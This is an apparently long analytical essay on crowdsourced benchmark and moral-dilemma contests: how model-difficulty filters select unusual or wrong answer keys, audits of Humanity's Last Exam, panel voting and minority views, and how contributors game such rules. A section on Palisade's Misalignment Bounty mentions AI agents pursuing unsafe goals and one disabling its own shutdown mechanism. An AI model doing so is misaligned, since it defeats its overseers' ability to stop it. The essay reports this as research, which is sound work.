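1. A contributor submits a question with the answer they think is right.
2. One or more AI models answer the question without seeing the contributor's answer.
3. A person or a program compares the answers.
4. If they match, the organiser rejects the question. If they differ, it goes to human reviewers.

After the third step, the organiser knows only that the comparison marked the two answers as different. The model may have reasoned badly, which is what the organiser hopes to find. But the contributor may have made the mistake, both answers may be defensible, or the answers may mean the same thing despite different wording.

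In the entry about Dana the baker, the answer key was that her reference should mention Tomas's labelling mistakes. Most current models would probably advise something similar, so the filter would reject the entry. If another contributor submitted the same dilemma with the opposite answer, that Dana should leave the mistakes out, the models would disagree with the key, and the entry would reach the experts only because its answer is less common.

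### Which answers survive?

Suppose a contest receives 1,000 dilemmas. In 900 of them, the contributor gives an answer that most people would endorse, and the models match it 95% of the time. The other 100 have unusual answers, which the models match 20% of the time. Some of the contributors who gave them have noticed something that other people miss, some hold a minority view, and some are mistaken.

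| | Common answers | Unusual answers | Unusual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Survive if models match 95% of common answers | 45 | 80 | 64% |
| Survive if models match 99% of common answers | 9 | 80 | 90% |

The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

odds of an unusual answer after the filter = odds before × (1 − match rate for unusual answers) / (1 − match rate for common answers)

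Before the filter, the odds are 1 to 9. The filter multiplies them by 0.80/0.05, or 16, which raises them to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. When models match 99% of the common answers, the multiplier rises to 80. So as models get better at giving common answers, the dilemmas that pass the filter become more unusual, even if contributors don't change what they write.

Requiring several models to fail has a similar effect. If two models with these match rates made errors independently and both had to fail, about 2 common answers and 64 unusual ones would remain. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so adding a second model would change the result less than this.

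The filter also gives contributors a reason to disagree with the models. In the example, a common answer has a 5% chance of reaching the experts and an unusual one has an 80% chance. At the lower Microsoft fee, a common answer would earn RMB 5 on average and an unusual one RMB 32, even if the experts accepted half of the common answers they saw and only a fifth of the unusual ones. People who sincerely hold the common view would have little reason to keep writing.

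All this assumes that the models' answers reflect the views of most potential entrants, which they may not. If developers trained the models mainly on the judgments of English-speaking annotators, the models could miss an answer that most people in Lagos would give. The filter would then let in a view that the models lack, which an organiser who wants a global dataset should welcome, but it would let in mistakes just as readily.

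### How did Humanity's Last Exam use the filter?

The best-documented contest with a difficulty filter is Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, ran it to collect academic questions that the leading models of the time could not answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The cash prizes formed a rank-order contest, while authorship worked more like payment per accepted question, except that it could be earned only once.

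Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 of the questions, fewer than one in five, and these went to human reviewers with graduate degrees, who helped the authors improve them. This left 6,000 candidates. The organisers published 2,500 of these, fewer than one for every 25 attempts, and kept a private set to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public questions.

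Mathematics makes up 41% of the public questions, and the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%. The organisers emphasised mathematics, so the filter was not the only cause of this imbalance. To find out how much the filter contributed, someone would need to compare the subjects of the 70,000 attempts with those of the 13,000 that passed.

If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers also encouraged the author to modify the question, for example by changing the number of answer choices, so that lucky guesses would not count as knowledge. But an author who can revise a question until the models fail may end up with one they fail only because it has become ambiguous.

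A contributor could do the same with Dana's dilemma, adding that Tomas has a sick child, then that the nursery bans nuts, then that Dana never trained him to label anything. At some point the models would change their advice while the contributor's answer stayed the same. The final version might expose a real weakness in the models, or the original answer might no longer make sense.

### How many of the exam's answers were wrong?

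In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, estimated that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the exam's chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. A conflict with the literature does not prove an answer wrong, especially as the exam accepted questions based on unpublished research, but 29% is too high to dismiss on those grounds.

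The organisers then ran their own check, reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if a single dissenting expert counts, and with 15.4% across the whole exam. FutureHouse looked for contradictory papers while the organisers asked experts for their opinions, so the two results could differ even if both teams did their work well.

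The largest audit covered all 2,500 questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had outside experts judge each question, answer and explanation. They also ran several AI models eight times on each question to see whether any reached the recorded answer, and their own experts made the final decision. Where a question seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and a further expert chose or combined them. The results were:

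| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as published | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then verified | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 73% includes revised questions that had a correct answer with a faulty explanation, and uncertain ones that may be fine, so not all of those answers were wrong. When the recorded answer needed fixing, it was usually incorrect rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted. Models had been losing marks for answers that the auditors later judged to be right. On the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%, and the other models gained at least 30 percentage points.

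The audit used AI models as well as experts, which could have biased some decisions towards the models' answers. Zhai and colleagues tried to guard against this by treating the models' agreement only as a clue and leaving the decisions to people.

In a more recent audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions. Physics PhD students then examined only the 98 questions it failed, and found a faulty question or answer key in 86 cases, a marking error in 4 and a real mistake by the model in 8. In one faulty case, the question's author had derived the right algebraic expression but got the final arithmetic wrong.

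The students also saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have made them more sympathetic to the model. Two reviewers examined 84 of the 98 questions and chose the same category for 60. A third reviewer settled the rest. Even if a quarter of the 86 verdicts were wrong, most of the remaining "failures" would still be faults in the exam.

### Did the prizes cause the errors?

FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail. Filtering for such questions could have concentrated honest mistakes that contributors would have made anyway, or the prizes could have led people to write worse questions.

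The filter alone could turn ordinary carelessness into a high error rate. Suppose one in twenty of the 70,000 attempts, or about 3,500, had a wrong answer key, and the models almost never matched a wrong key. Nearly all of those attempts would get past the models and make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers, close to FutureHouse's estimate for chemistry and biology. The real starting rate is unknown. It may have been higher than one in twenty, because some of the attempts were probably revisions of earlier ones and the reviewers must have removed some errors before publication.

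Ansari and colleagues' results on other physics tests also help separate the two explanations. Three of these tests drew mostly on existing exercises and exams, whose writers presumably were not trying to make an AI model fail.

| Test | Questions | Model failed | Faulty question or key | Marking error | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
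| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

On UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate exercises, 18 of the model's 22 failures came from faulty questions or answer keys. Nobody had been paid to stump a model, yet keeping only the questions it failed would still have produced a mostly faulty collection. This is strong evidence that the questions a good model fails are more likely to have mistakes in the answer key.

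The evidence that prizes made the questions worse is weaker. At least 43% of the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam were faulty, compared with at least 13% to 26% in the other three tests. These are minimums, because nobody audited the questions that the model answered correctly. The difference fits FutureHouse's claim, but the exam's questions were also new, very difficult and already filtered by earlier models. Reviewers checked every question in CMT-Benchmark, an expert-written test of condensed matter theory, and 30 of the 50 were faulty, so it may just be difficult to write hard, original questions without errors.

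The exam's reviewers had a five-minute limit and did not have to confirm that every answer was correct. With thorough checking, the same prizes and filter might have led to far fewer published errors.

A fair test of the incentive would randomly offer some contributors a prize for good questions and others the same prize for good questions that models fail. Reviewers would then check all the answers, including those that models matched, without knowing which offer each contributor had received. Without such a test, FutureHouse's claim is plausible, but the audits provide much stronger evidence for the effect of the filter than for the effect of the money.

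The marking errors matter for dilemmas too. In one PHYBench question about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and the answer key was √6P/18. These are equal, but the scoring program gave the model zero. A program that misses this could easily treat "Dana should be honest about the labels" and "Dana should mention the nuts" as different answers. Such entries would stay in the dataset even though the models and the contributor agreed.

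### What changes when the questions are moral?

The audits of Humanity's Last Exam were possible because the organisers had asked for precise questions with answers that experts in the field would accept. They banned open-ended questions and subjective interpretations and, according to Phan and colleagues, told reviewers to give questions about morality a score of zero. The exam therefore excluded the questions that make up a values contest.

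FutureHouse could check biology answers by searching for papers that contradicted them, but no paper could show whether Dana owes Tomas her silence. If an auditor asked a thousand people about her dilemma and 90% rejected the answer key, this would show only that the answer is unusual, because the contributor might have seen something that the 90% missed. Auditors can therefore find a mistake in a chemistry key years later, but a careless moral judgment can stay in a dataset indefinitely because they can mistake it for an original one.

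Zhai and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem. They attempted repairs only in subjects where independent experts could settle the answer, such as mathematics and chemistry, and generally left questions that depended on subjective conventions in the uncertain group. They could confirm the answers to fewer than 30% of the humanities and social science questions they had not verified at the first stage. For most of the rest, they could not tell whether the answer was right or wrong. An audit of moral dilemmas would probably leave many more entries uncertain.

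Preference data, in which each item records which of two answers is better, are closer to moral judgments. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a manual review of 27 items on which every generative model in a panel disagreed with the recorded preference. Some were matters of taste. In several mathematics items, both answers were correct and differed mainly in whether formulas were typeset or written in plain text. In another item, one answer gave genetics flashcards in the requested format but with factual errors, while the preferred answer ignored the format and got the facts right. Unanimous disagreement with the recorded preference did not mean that the models had reasoned badly.

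If a developer used the 125 dilemmas that passed the filter in the earlier example as a test, a model that always gave the common answer would score 36%. With the stricter filter, it would score 10%. A newspaper could then report that AI fails nine out of ten moral questions, even though the model had answered every question the way most people would endorse. To interpret such a score, readers would need to know how many people agree with each answer in the key.

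### What did the Inverse Scaling Prize do differently?

One earlier contest paid people to find AI failures that might matter for alignment. In 2022, NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* offered a $100,000 grand prize and another $150,000 in smaller prizes for important tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Larger models usually do better, so the organisers hoped exceptions would reveal where training teaches models something people don't want.

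The first round drew 43 submissions and produced four third prizes, according to *Inverse Scaling Prize*. The second round produced seven more. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) gives a total of 99 submissions, while *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* gives more than 80 unique ones, so the larger figure may include duplicates. Either way, roughly one submission in eight or nine won a prize. The organisers awarded no first or second prizes because they found no failure robust and important enough in the long term to deserve the grand prize, and they judged no other entry to be above third-prize level.

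To win, an entrant had to find a failure that got worse as models grew, not just one question that one model got wrong. The organisers tested for this on several families of models, including some they had held back. They also had crowdworkers attempt the tasks, many of which people found easy.

The human check is important because a wrong answer key can produce inverse scaling by itself. If the key is wrong and larger models are more often right, they will match it less often, so scores will fall steadily with size even though the models are improving. A moral dataset has the same weakness if larger models are better at giving the common answer and the key records an unusual one.

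*Inverse Scaling* identifies four likely causes of the failures. Models may repeat a memorised sequence instead of following instructions, imitate undesirable patterns in their training data, solve an easier task that resembles the real one, or follow examples that are correct but misleading. Some of these could produce good moral dilemmas. Suppose Tomas applies to be a furniture shop's delivery driver rather than a nursery cook. Most people would say that Dana needn't mention the nuts, but a model that learned to favour full disclosure in every question about references might still tell her to. This entry would pass a difficulty filter and have an answer that most people endorse, as an organiser would want.

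Some of the trends later reversed. On certain tasks, performance fell as models grew and then rose again in still larger models, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. On others, performance first improved and then declined. A failure recorded one year may therefore be a poor guide to the next year's models. An organiser who publishes dilemmas chosen by a difficulty filter should record which models failed each one and when, and should test newer models before calling the dilemmas hard.

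### What happens when people write to fool a model?

In adversarial data collection, people write examples meant to make a particular model fail. For *Adversarial NLI* (2020), Nie and colleagues asked writers to fool a model that judged whether one sentence followed from another. Other people then checked the examples that had fooled it, which made it harder for a writer to succeed by mislabeling an example. The researchers repeated the process against stronger models.

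*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik et al., 2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write reading questions either to fool a model or with no model to beat. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a varied collection of ordinary ones. Because the assignment was random, differences between the writers can't easily explain the result. It suggests that training a model on hard cases can make it better at those but worse at everyday ones, although questions about a text have more definite answers than dilemmas do.

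A developer who trained a model only on dilemmas that earlier models had failed could run into a similar problem. In most of these dilemmas the obvious answer is wrong according to the answer key, so the model might learn to distrust obvious answers in general. Mixing in some of the dilemmas that the filter rejected would reduce this risk, though nobody has tested this for moral data.

ETHICS, one of the best-known datasets of moral judgments, was filtered for both human agreement and difficulty. Hendrycks, who later helped to lead Humanity's Last Exam, introduced it with colleagues in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2021). Its more than 130,000 examples cover justice, duties, virtues, wellbeing and common-sense morality. Crowdworkers wrote many of the short scenarios, and the researchers kept those on which other workers agreed. For longer stories from Reddit, they required at least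 95% of voters to give the same verdict. They then applied adversarial filtering to examples that had passed these checks to make a harder version of the test.

If an agreement check of this kind removed 90 of the 100 unusual answers and none of the common ones, 8 unusual answers and 45 common ones would remain after the difficulty filter. The unusual share would then be 15%, instead of the 64% calculated earlier. But if the models matched 99% of common answers, only 9 common answers would remain, and the unusual share would be 47%.

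The check has a serious drawback for a values contest. ETHICS is meant to cover judgments that most people share, and it leaves out cases where they disagree. If an organiser applied the same rule, Dana's dilemma might never reach the AI models, and neither would most minority views or new insights. The organiser could instead ask several people to answer each dilemma before the AI stage and record how their answers split, without rejecting any dilemmas. Reviewers could then see whether the models had failed a question that people find easy or had taken one side of a real disagreement.

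### Is the filter still worth using?

There is a good case for the filter. A test question that every model answers correctly doesn't help compare them, and a model that already gives the recorded answer learns little from training on it. In the example, the 45 common answers that models miss make up 4.5% of all submissions but 36% of those that pass the filter, so experts come across them eight times as often. If reviewing a dilemma costs RMB 50, reading 125 instead of 1,000 also saves RMB 43,750.

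When models fail a question, that doesn't always mean the question is bad, either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a check of 73 multiple-choice questions from ordinary statistics exams. The researchers went back to the exam materials for every question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found and corrected two errors in the answer key, both in a high school exam. The other questions that nearly all the models missed were difficult, depended on an image or referred to another question. These exams had few errors, so the researchers could correct them quickly by hand.

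Expert review could do the same for dilemmas if the experts can recognise a mistake. Suppose 50 of the 80 surviving unusual answers are plain mistakes, and the experts reject 40 of them and keep everything else. The final dataset would have 85 dilemmas, 10 of them (12%) with mistaken answers. If the experts caught only 10 of the mistakes, 35% of the remaining dilemmas would have mistaken answers. The experts might also reject minority views and insights along with the errors, and they often disagree about which answers are errors.

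Mistakes would be easier to catch if experts answered a dilemma before seeing the contributor's answer. Ansari and colleagues used a version of this for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, another expert-written test, by asking reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. An expert who has already thought about the dilemma about Dana's reference is less likely to accept a persuasive justification for an answer that overlooks the children.

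The second is to ask the models how confident they are. When Zhai and colleagues repaired questions with faulty wording, the models' average stated confidence rose by about 2 to 11 percentage points. Low confidence may therefore mean that a dilemma leaves out a fact needed to answer it. It could equally mean that the dilemma is hard, so it is a reason to review the dilemma rather than reject it.

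An organiser can also test whether the filter selects for answers that experts reject. Suppose the Microsoft contest's experts received 100 entries where the models had failed to match the contributor's answer and 100 where they had matched it, in random order and without being told which were which. If the experts endorsed the contributor's answer in 90 of the matched entries but only 40 of the others, the filter would be selecting heavily for answers that they reject. If the two figures were close, it would mostly be finding dilemmas that are hard for AI. The extra 100 reviews would cost RMB 5,000 at RMB 50 each, and the organiser could add the best of the dilemmas that the filter had rejected to the dataset.

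## What do judges accept as a good answer to a moral question?

Suppose two people submit Dana's dilemma about the reference. One answers that she should mention the labelling mistakes, and the other that she should leave them out. The AI models advise her to refuse to give a reference, so both entries reach the experts. If the experts accept both, any model that takes the test will get at least one of them wrong. If they accept only one, they have to decide whether Dana should mention the mistakes.

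Nobody has published data on how experts make this choice in a contest for moral dilemmas. The closest evidence comes from philosophers who wrote marking schemes for AI models, from people who judged everyday conflicts online, and from a contest for examples of AI misbehaviour.

### What can a reviewer check?

Reviewers can check a good deal about an entry without taking sides on its moral question. They can test clarity by asking a colleague to read the entry and say what Dana knows and what Tomas wants. They can test originality by searching published datasets and earlier entries. An entry is incoherent if its justification puts the children's safety first but its answer tells Dana to keep quiet about the nuts. Realism is harder for an academic panel to judge, because the panel may not include anyone who has run a nursery and would know whether nurseries ask a cook's previous employer about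 allergens.

Two reviewers can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether Dana should mention the mistakes, because they may weigh loyalty and risk differently. Microsoft Research Asia does not list the rightness of the answer among the criteria for its experts, although its AI stage has already treated that answer as correct.

Reviewers may bring in their own view anyway when they assess the justification, since it is easier to find flaws in an argument when you reject its conclusion. Even if they don't, the quality of the justification might not help them choose between Dana's two answers. *MoReBench* (2025) reports a test of this. Experts in moral philosophy had written marking rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. For 30 of these, one group of experts wrote a good argument for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group wrote a good argument for the opposite conclusion. An AI judge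 then marked both against the rubric. The average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly.

Thirty dilemmas are too few to rule out a small bias. The rubrics could also have favoured one side in some dilemmas and the other side in others, and these biases would cancel out in the average. Still, if a competent philosopher can argue equally well for either answer, a good justification is weak evidence that the answer is right.

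People do not agree very closely on which moral answer is better reasoned, either. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) showed members of the public pairs of answers to moral scenarios and asked which did better on five points, such as picking out the relevant facts and reaching a clear conclusion. In the second of two experiments, an average of 73% of raters chose the more popular answer. With eight or nine raters per comparison, random choices would produce an average majority of about 64%, so agreement was only modestly better than chance.

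The same raters did not prefer professional philosophers' answers to lay people's. This comparison used only 12 scenarios and nine philosophers, and the researchers had picked the best answer from each group for every scenario. But the result raises the possibility that an academic panel rewards qualities that most readers don't notice or care about.

Even a preference for clear entries may lead reviewers to reject dilemmas whose irrelevant details make them hard for AI. On 12 dilemmas from published datasets, Kilov and colleagues found that four of six AI models beat lay people at identifying the morally relevant facts, and none did worse. On 12 new scenarios that mixed those facts with irrelevant details, three of the models did worse than lay people and none did better. The models may have seen the published dilemmas in training, which would explain part of the reversal.

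### How does a panel treat a minority view?

Now suppose that experts do judge the answer. In cases like Dana's, 70% of them put honesty first and 30% put loyalty first. The contest receives 1,000 entries that split the same way, each judge accepts only entries that share their view, and the organiser picks judges at random. With a majority vote of three, an honesty entry passes if at least two of its judges put honesty first:

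0.7³ + (3 × 0.7² × 0.3) = 0.784

The same formula with 0.3 and 0.7 swapped gives a loyalty entry a 21.6% chance. The table shows the expected results under this rule and four others.

| Rule | Honesty entries accepted (of 700) | Loyalty entries accepted (of 300) | Loyalty share of accepted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 490 | 90 | 16% |
| Majority of three | 549 | 65 | 11% |
| Majority of seven | 612 | 38 | 6% |
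| All three must accept | 240 | 8 | 3% |
| Any one of three is enough | 681 | 197 | 22% |

Under every rule, loyalty's share falls below the 30% it had among both the experts and the entries. The larger side benefits from writing more entries and from filling more seats on the panels. Adding judges makes the imbalance worse, since a larger panel is more likely to have the same majority as the experts as a whole. Requiring all three judges to agree nearly eliminates the minority view and rejects three-quarters of all entries.

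Someone who believes Dana's dilemma has a right answer could welcome the same numbers. If each expert independently has a 70% chance of finding it, a majority of three finds it 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87% of the time. Whether a panel is correcting errors or suppressing a minority therefore depends on whether there is a right answer and whether experts tend to find it, neither of which we can determine from the votes.

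Real judges are less rigid than this. If each judge also accepted half of the entries they disagreed with, on the grounds that the answers were defensible, loyalty's share would be 25% when two of three judges must accept an entry and 16% when all three must. An instruction to accept any answer that a reasonable person could defend might protect minority views more than any change to the voting rule, if judges followed it.

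The calculation also assumes that judges don't influence one another. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked 2,159 people to judge everyday conflicts from Reddit and say how confident they were. Some participants then saw what share of Reddit commenters agreed with them, but none of the commenters' arguments. When everyone answered again, those who had seen this share changed their verdict or lost confidence in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% in a control group.

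People who learned that they were in the minority wavered far more often (27.3%) than those who learned that they were in the majority (7.9%). Another group also saw how certain the commenters on each side sounded. In that group, people in the majority wavered in 4.0% of cases when commenters on their own side sounded at least as certain as those on the other, and in 11.7% when they sounded less certain. The commenters' relative certainty made no clear difference for people in the minority.

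These participants were not experts, and the opinions they saw came from strangers on Reddit rather than colleagues. A judge might care less about strangers' opinions, or more about those of a senior professor on the same panel. If judges react at all similarly, though, seeing each other's scores would push the panel further towards the majority. The organiser can prevent this by collecting every judge's score before any discussion. Judges could then revise their scores after hearing the arguments, and the organiser could keep both sets to see whose scores changed.

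### How often do people disagree?

A panel can suppress a minority view only if its experts disagree. Disagreement among the public is well documented. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) collected 22,451 dilemmas posted in the second half of 2024 on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts drew 684,360 replies, about 30 each. The researchers kept the full split of verdicts on each dilemma and gave each dilemma a consensus score, from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for complete agreement. If 21 of 30 people sided with the poster, the dilemma would score 0.7.

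The published breakdown of scores covers only the 1,618 dilemmas that Russo and colleagues kept for testing AI models, so it doesn't show how many of the 22,451 scored near 0.5. Each fifth of the scale from 0.5 to 1.0 contains 323 or 324 of the test dilemmas, and a sample this evenly balanced can't show how common disagreement is on the forum. Chen and colleagues also chose their dilemmas to include plenty of disagreement. In 105 of the 135, at least 30% of commenters took the less popular side. They also describe SCRUPLES, an earlier collection from the same forum with 625,000 judgments on 32,000 dilemmas, in which people were often divided.

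Many everyday dilemmas therefore split the public, but these studies don't give a reliable percentage because the forum attracts conflicts that somebody already thinks are worth arguing about. A contest that asks for hard cases would probably attract more divisive ones. None of these studies collected experts' verdicts, so the 70–30 split among experts is only an illustration. An organiser could measure the real split by having every expert answer the same 50 dilemmas before the contest opens.

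### How do written criteria steer entries?

Judging criteria can influence what people submit to a contest, because entrants write to meet them. In August and September 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a contest for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) report in *Misalignment Bounty* that the contest received 295 submissions and made nine awards: one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250.

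Palisade judged submissions against eight criteria. Four were about whether the misbehaviour was real and serious. It had to be within reach of current or near-future AI, be plausible, cause genuine harm and arise without contrived prompting. The fifth criterion was novelty. The other three were about the audience. Entries needed "viral potential", a threat that non-experts could easily grasp, and a core scenario explainable in two or three sentences.

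To select the winners, Palisade ran an AI agent in the test environment each entrant supplied. A language model searched the records for genuine misalignment, then people analysed all the examples and rewarded the most compelling ones.

These criteria suited Palisade's aim of raising awareness of AI risks, but they would be a poor way to find out which kinds of misbehaviour are most common or most dangerous. A subtle failure that takes a page to explain would do badly on three of the eight criteria, however serious it was. In its guidance, Palisade preferred an AI that disables its own shutdown mechanism to an obscure attack on the training process. Turtayev and colleagues also acknowledge that entrants could refine a submission until it passed, so the winning examples differ from misbehaviour that someone comes across by chance. How far the audience criteria changed the entries is unknown,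 because there was no second contest without them.

A dilemma contest that rewarded viral potential would probably receive more entries about who gets the last hospital bed than about which sibling should pay for their mother's new boiler. Microsoft Research Asia rewards "quality and impact", which is a milder standard, but some contributors might take "impact" to mean drama and others the number of people who face the problem.

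Palisade also released a dataset of the contest submissions, which lets outsiders compare winning and losing entries. If the organiser of a dilemma contest did the same and included the judges' votes, other researchers could count how many minority answers the panel had rejected. The organiser would need contributors' consent, especially for dilemmas based on real people.

### What could replace a single answer key?

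One option is to score a model's reasoning instead of its conclusion. In *MoReBench*, each dilemma has a rubric of at least 20 criteria, with weights from −3 for something seriously harmful to +3 for something essential. For Dana's dilemma, a rubric might give 3 points for noticing the danger to the children, 2 for recognising that she owes Tomas some loyalty and 2 for suggesting that she talk to him first. Either of the two answers could earn all seven points.

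Rubrics make marking more consistent. When two experts independently checked which criteria three AI models' responses had met, their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the rubric's writer still has to make value judgments. If the danger to the children is worth 3 points and the hardship to Tomas's family is worth 1, the rubric already favours honesty. About 8% of the criteria in *MoReBench* concern harmful or illegal advice, and a rubric writer who thinks Dana's silence would endanger children could reasonably count advice to stay silent as harmful.

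A second expert reviewed every rubric to reduce individual bias, but the two could easily share blind spots. Of the 53 experts, 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, none came from China or any African country, and nearly three-quarters were men.

Most of the cost of rubrics comes from writing them. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria, about 23 per dilemma. If writing and checking one rubric took two hours at RMB 200 an hour, it would cost RMB 400, twice Microsoft's lower fee for the dilemma itself. Marking is much cheaper. An open-weight AI model made about 7,000 marking decisions for $1.91, with accuracy close to that of the best model tested, which cost $156.

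Rubrics also tend to favour long answers, which have more chances to mention something on the list, so *MoReBench* reports a second score that corrects for length. A bigger problem is that developers may not be able to tell from the rubric what the model should advise. A model could get full marks for arguing well for honesty in one answer and for silence in another answer to the same question.

A dataset can also record how people's answers split, for example that 70% of respondents would mention the mistakes and 30% would not. A developer could then ask a model the same question many times and compare the proportions. Russo and colleagues did this with ten models, which came close to the human split when people largely agreed. When people were evenly divided, the proportions for OpenAI's models were off by about 34 percentage points on average, because the models often kept giving the same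 verdict. When the researchers prompted models with values that people tend to mention on each topic, the average gap across all the dilemmas was 8 points, compared with 22 for the best method without those values. An answer key that recorded only the majority verdict would not have shown the problem or the improvement.

The main cost is paying enough people to answer. Chen and colleagues paid participants £1.95 for a session that covered two dilemmas, or about £1 per dilemma. At that rate, 30 answers would cost about £30, which is more than Microsoft's lower fee. If 70% of the 30 people chose honesty, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points. Asking 100 people would reduce it to 9 points but cost about £100.

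A split also doesn't show whether a minority view is a mistake or an insight that most people miss, and it isn't clear how a model should use the figures. A person who asks whether to disclose a safety risk does not want the model to give a different answer three times in ten. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes people ask repeatedly, when most see only one reply. They suggest that a single reply could combine several perspectives.

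An organiser could instead accept only answers approved by groups that usually disagree. Suppose each entry goes to one judge who puts honesty first and one who puts loyalty first, and both must accept it. If judges accept only their own side's answers, nothing passes. If they also accept half of the other side's, half of all entries pass, with the same 70–30 split as the submissions. Requiring both judges' approval removes the advantage the larger side had under majority voting.

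The rule gives this result only when both sides are equally tolerant. Otherwise, the less tolerant side gains an advantage by rejecting more of the other side's entries. If honesty judges accept 20% of loyalty entries while loyalty judges accept 80% of honesty entries, loyalty's share of the dataset falls to about 10%, slightly lower than under a majority vote of three.

The organiser would also have to work out which groups usually disagree, which may depend on the subject. Judges who disagree about honesty and loyalty may agree about elderly parents. Past votes could help identify the groups, but a new contest has none, so its organiser would first need to pay judges to answer a set of trial dilemmas.

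The rule favours compromises even when the groups are well chosen. Both judges might approve if Dana asked Tomas to tell the nursery about the mistakes himself. They would be less likely to agree if Tomas had already refused and the nursery needed her reference by five o'clock. The dataset could therefore lose the version in which she has to choose.

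## How do contributors game the rules?

A contributor might guess that judges from opposing camps would both approve of a compromise, and write one without believing in it. The entry would satisfy the rules, but the organiser wanted the contributor's own judgment. Nobody has documented this kind of gaming in a contest for moral dilemmas. The evidence of gaming comes from paid surveys, software projects and contests for other kinds of work, and some tactics have only been predicted.

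### Which tactics fit which rules?

| Rule | Tactic | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A fee for each accepted item | Submitting many small variants of one case | Predicted |
| A question counts only if an AI model fails it | Rewording and resubmitting until the model slips | Humanity's Last Exam drew many attempts, but its organisers allowed revisions |
| Judges decide, and entrants can guess their tastes | Arguing for the position the judges probably hold | Predicted |
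| A higher fee for more important entries | Exaggerating what is at stake | Reported in software security |
| A cap or ban on individuals | Opening more accounts | Reported in software security, suspected in paid surveys |
| A fee that doesn't depend on who drafted the text | Having an AI model write the entry | Documented in surveys, translation contests and software security |

A contributor who has sold the dilemma about Dana's reference could change the nuts to milk and the nursery to a care home, then sell it again. If a test of 1,000 dilemmas included fifty such variants, 5% of a model's score would depend on how it handled one conflict.

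Retries work because models don't always give the same answer. Suppose a model agrees with a contributor 95% of the time and disagrees the other 5% by chance. A contributor who submits the dilemma 14 times, changing a few words each time, has about an even chance of getting it past the filter (1 − 0.95^14 = 51%). The dataset would record a weakness that the model doesn't have. If the organiser asked the model five times and required at least three failures, each submission would have about a 1 in 860 chance of passing by luck. This would not stop someone who privately tests wordings until one reliably confuses the model.

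Contributors could also earn more by guessing the judges' views and arguing for them. In the earlier example with panels of three judges, honesty entries had a 78% chance of acceptance and loyalty entries had a 22% chance. A contributor who believes in loyalty but wants the fee would be more than three times as likely to earn it by arguing for honesty. The dataset would then contain fewer arguments for loyalty, both because judges reject them and because contributors stop submitting them.

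The reports from software security come mainly from curl, a free program for transferring data. Until January 2026 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for each security flaw that its team confirmed, much as a dilemma contest pays for each entry its experts accept. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, said that people labelled every report critical because critical flaws paid more. He also tried banning people who sent AI-written junk, but they could open a new account the next day. Microsoft's higher rate for "quality and impact" could similarly tempt a contributor to raise the stakes of a minor dilemma by adding a dying child.

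Contributors who submit a model's opinion as their own are gaming the contest if the organiser has no rule against machine-written text, and cheating if it does. Microsoft Research Asia's challenge site has no such rule, although the guidelines for registered entrants may include one.

### How much paid work do AI models write?

Liu and colleagues developed their 2026 model of shortlists, discussed earlier, partly in response to a surge in entries. They report that competition rose sharply on the freelancing site Freelancer and in Kaggle's Playground Series after ChatGPT appeared. They show the rise in a chart but give no figure in the main text, and they don't test what caused it. The sites may have grown for other reasons, and the extra entrants may have done their own work.

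Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured AI use more directly. In July and August 2025 they paid Americans $1.25 to take a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They recorded when people copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, and asked them whether they had used AI. They flagged 8% of 50 participants as likely AI users on Prolific, a site geared towards academic research, and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

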